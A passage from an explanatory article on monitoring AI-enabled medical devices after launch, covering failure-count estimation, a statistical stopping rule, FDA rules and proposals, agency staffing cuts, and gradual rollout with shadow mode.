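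Outcomes are harder to confirm for devices that act alone. With an ICD, the manufacturer would have to arrange for someone to download the recording after every death, including deaths that look like ordinary heart disease. Some failures would still go unnoticed, but two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many. Suppose complaints reveal 20 failures and an audit of hospital records reveals 30, with 10 appearing in both. The audit found half of the failures that the complaints had revealed, so it probably found about half of all failures, and the total is about

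$$\frac{20 \times 30}{10} = 60.$$

The two searches together found 40 cases, which leaves about 20 that neither found. If both searches tend to find the same obvious cases, the true total is higher.

Each entry in the log should include the software version and whether the learned function was on. If one version fails 9 times in 90,000 uses and its replacement fails 11 times in 10,000, the combined rate is 1 in 5,000, but the replacement's rate is about 1 in 900.

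The manufacturer also needs a stopping rule, fixed before the first patient, that states how many failures will make it pause the function. Without one, it can explain away each failure as it comes. A common statistical method compares a tolerable failure rate $p_0$ with an unacceptable one $p_1$, and stops when the observed failures are 20 times as likely under the unacceptable rate. After $n$ uses with $k$ failures, that happens when

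$$k \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} - n\,(p_1 - p_0) \ge \ln 20.$$

For a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000 and an unacceptable rate of 1 in 2,000, the rule works out as follows:

| Dangerous failure | Pause if it happens within |
|---|---|
| Second | 560 uses |
| Third | 4,600 uses |
| Fourth | 8,600 uses |
| Fifth | 12,600 uses |

A device that meets the tolerable rate has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering a pause, however often the manufacturer checks, provided the uses are independent. A device with the unacceptable rate has an even chance of triggering one within about 6,600 uses, during which it would fail dangerously about three times. If staff notice only half of the failures, the same device would need about 37,000 uses to reach an even chance, and would fail dangerously about 18 times in that period.

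### What the FDA requires and proposes

The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. It does not generally require makers of AI-enabled devices to measure how often their devices fail in use. It can demand a study of a particular device, as it did for the Jewel defibrillator. Section 522 of the US device law also lets it order surveillance of some higher-risk devices, including long-term implants.

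The draft lifecycle guidance goes further. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" because performance can degrade over time. Even if finalized, this would be only a recommendation. Change control plans can include performance requirements for the changes they cover, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance on their contents is also nonbinding.

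The FDA has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the agency's questions cover six areas, including performance metrics, data sources and what should trigger a response. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* adds that the agency asked how companies include clinical outcomes and user feedback in their data. These are close to the right questions, but the request for comment doesn't require manufacturers to do anything.

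Researchers have made firmer proposals. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report quarterly on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use a device. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. An expiry date would give manufacturers a strong reason to record uses and failures, and it would suit a device with a moderate target failure rate. A product with 30,000 logged uses a year and no failures could support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 within its first year.

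FDA staff would have to check the results. Reuters reports that a unit of about 40 scientists who assessed AI in devices lost about 15 to layoffs and departures in early 2025. A second unit, which wrote policy on such devices, shrank from about 30 people to about 20. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled since then. A government spokesperson replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to these devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

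GAO found that the FDA often skipped reviews of manufacturers' progress reports and in-person checks of recalls because it had too few staff, according to 24x7. MedTech Dive notes that these findings cover a period before the 2025 cuts.

### Learning at the patients' risk

Only large-scale use can reveal very rare failures, and waiting also harms patients. Good monitoring and a stopping rule can expose a bad device after only a few dangerous failures, about three in the example above. If clinicians catch nine in ten such failures, there is a fair chance that nobody gets hurt.

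If the device acts alone and a failure is usually fatal, learning the same thing takes about three deaths. Later patients benefit most because they get the safer version. The earlier patients can accept the risk only if someone has told them that the failure rate is still unknown. This is common, because few manufacturers have tested their devices on patient outcomes before launch, but patients seldom hear about it.

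The speed of the launch matters as much as the rule for pausing it. Suppose it takes 30 days to confirm whether a use ended in a dangerous failure. At 1,000 uses a day, a device that fails dangerously once in 2,000 uses would cause about 15 more dangerous failures while the manufacturer waited for the results that trigger the pause. At 50 uses a day, it would probably cause one at most.

A manufacturer can therefore learn from use more safely by starting with few patients and adding more only as results are confirmed. If a learned component controls treatment, the manufacturer should first run it in shadow mode, where its output doesn't affect treatment, so that its earliest errors harm nobody. This slows sales, and a company with competitors is unlikely to do it voluntarily. The FDA could make it a condition of authorization for devices that act alone, and let manufacturers of software that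 only informs a clinician expand faster.
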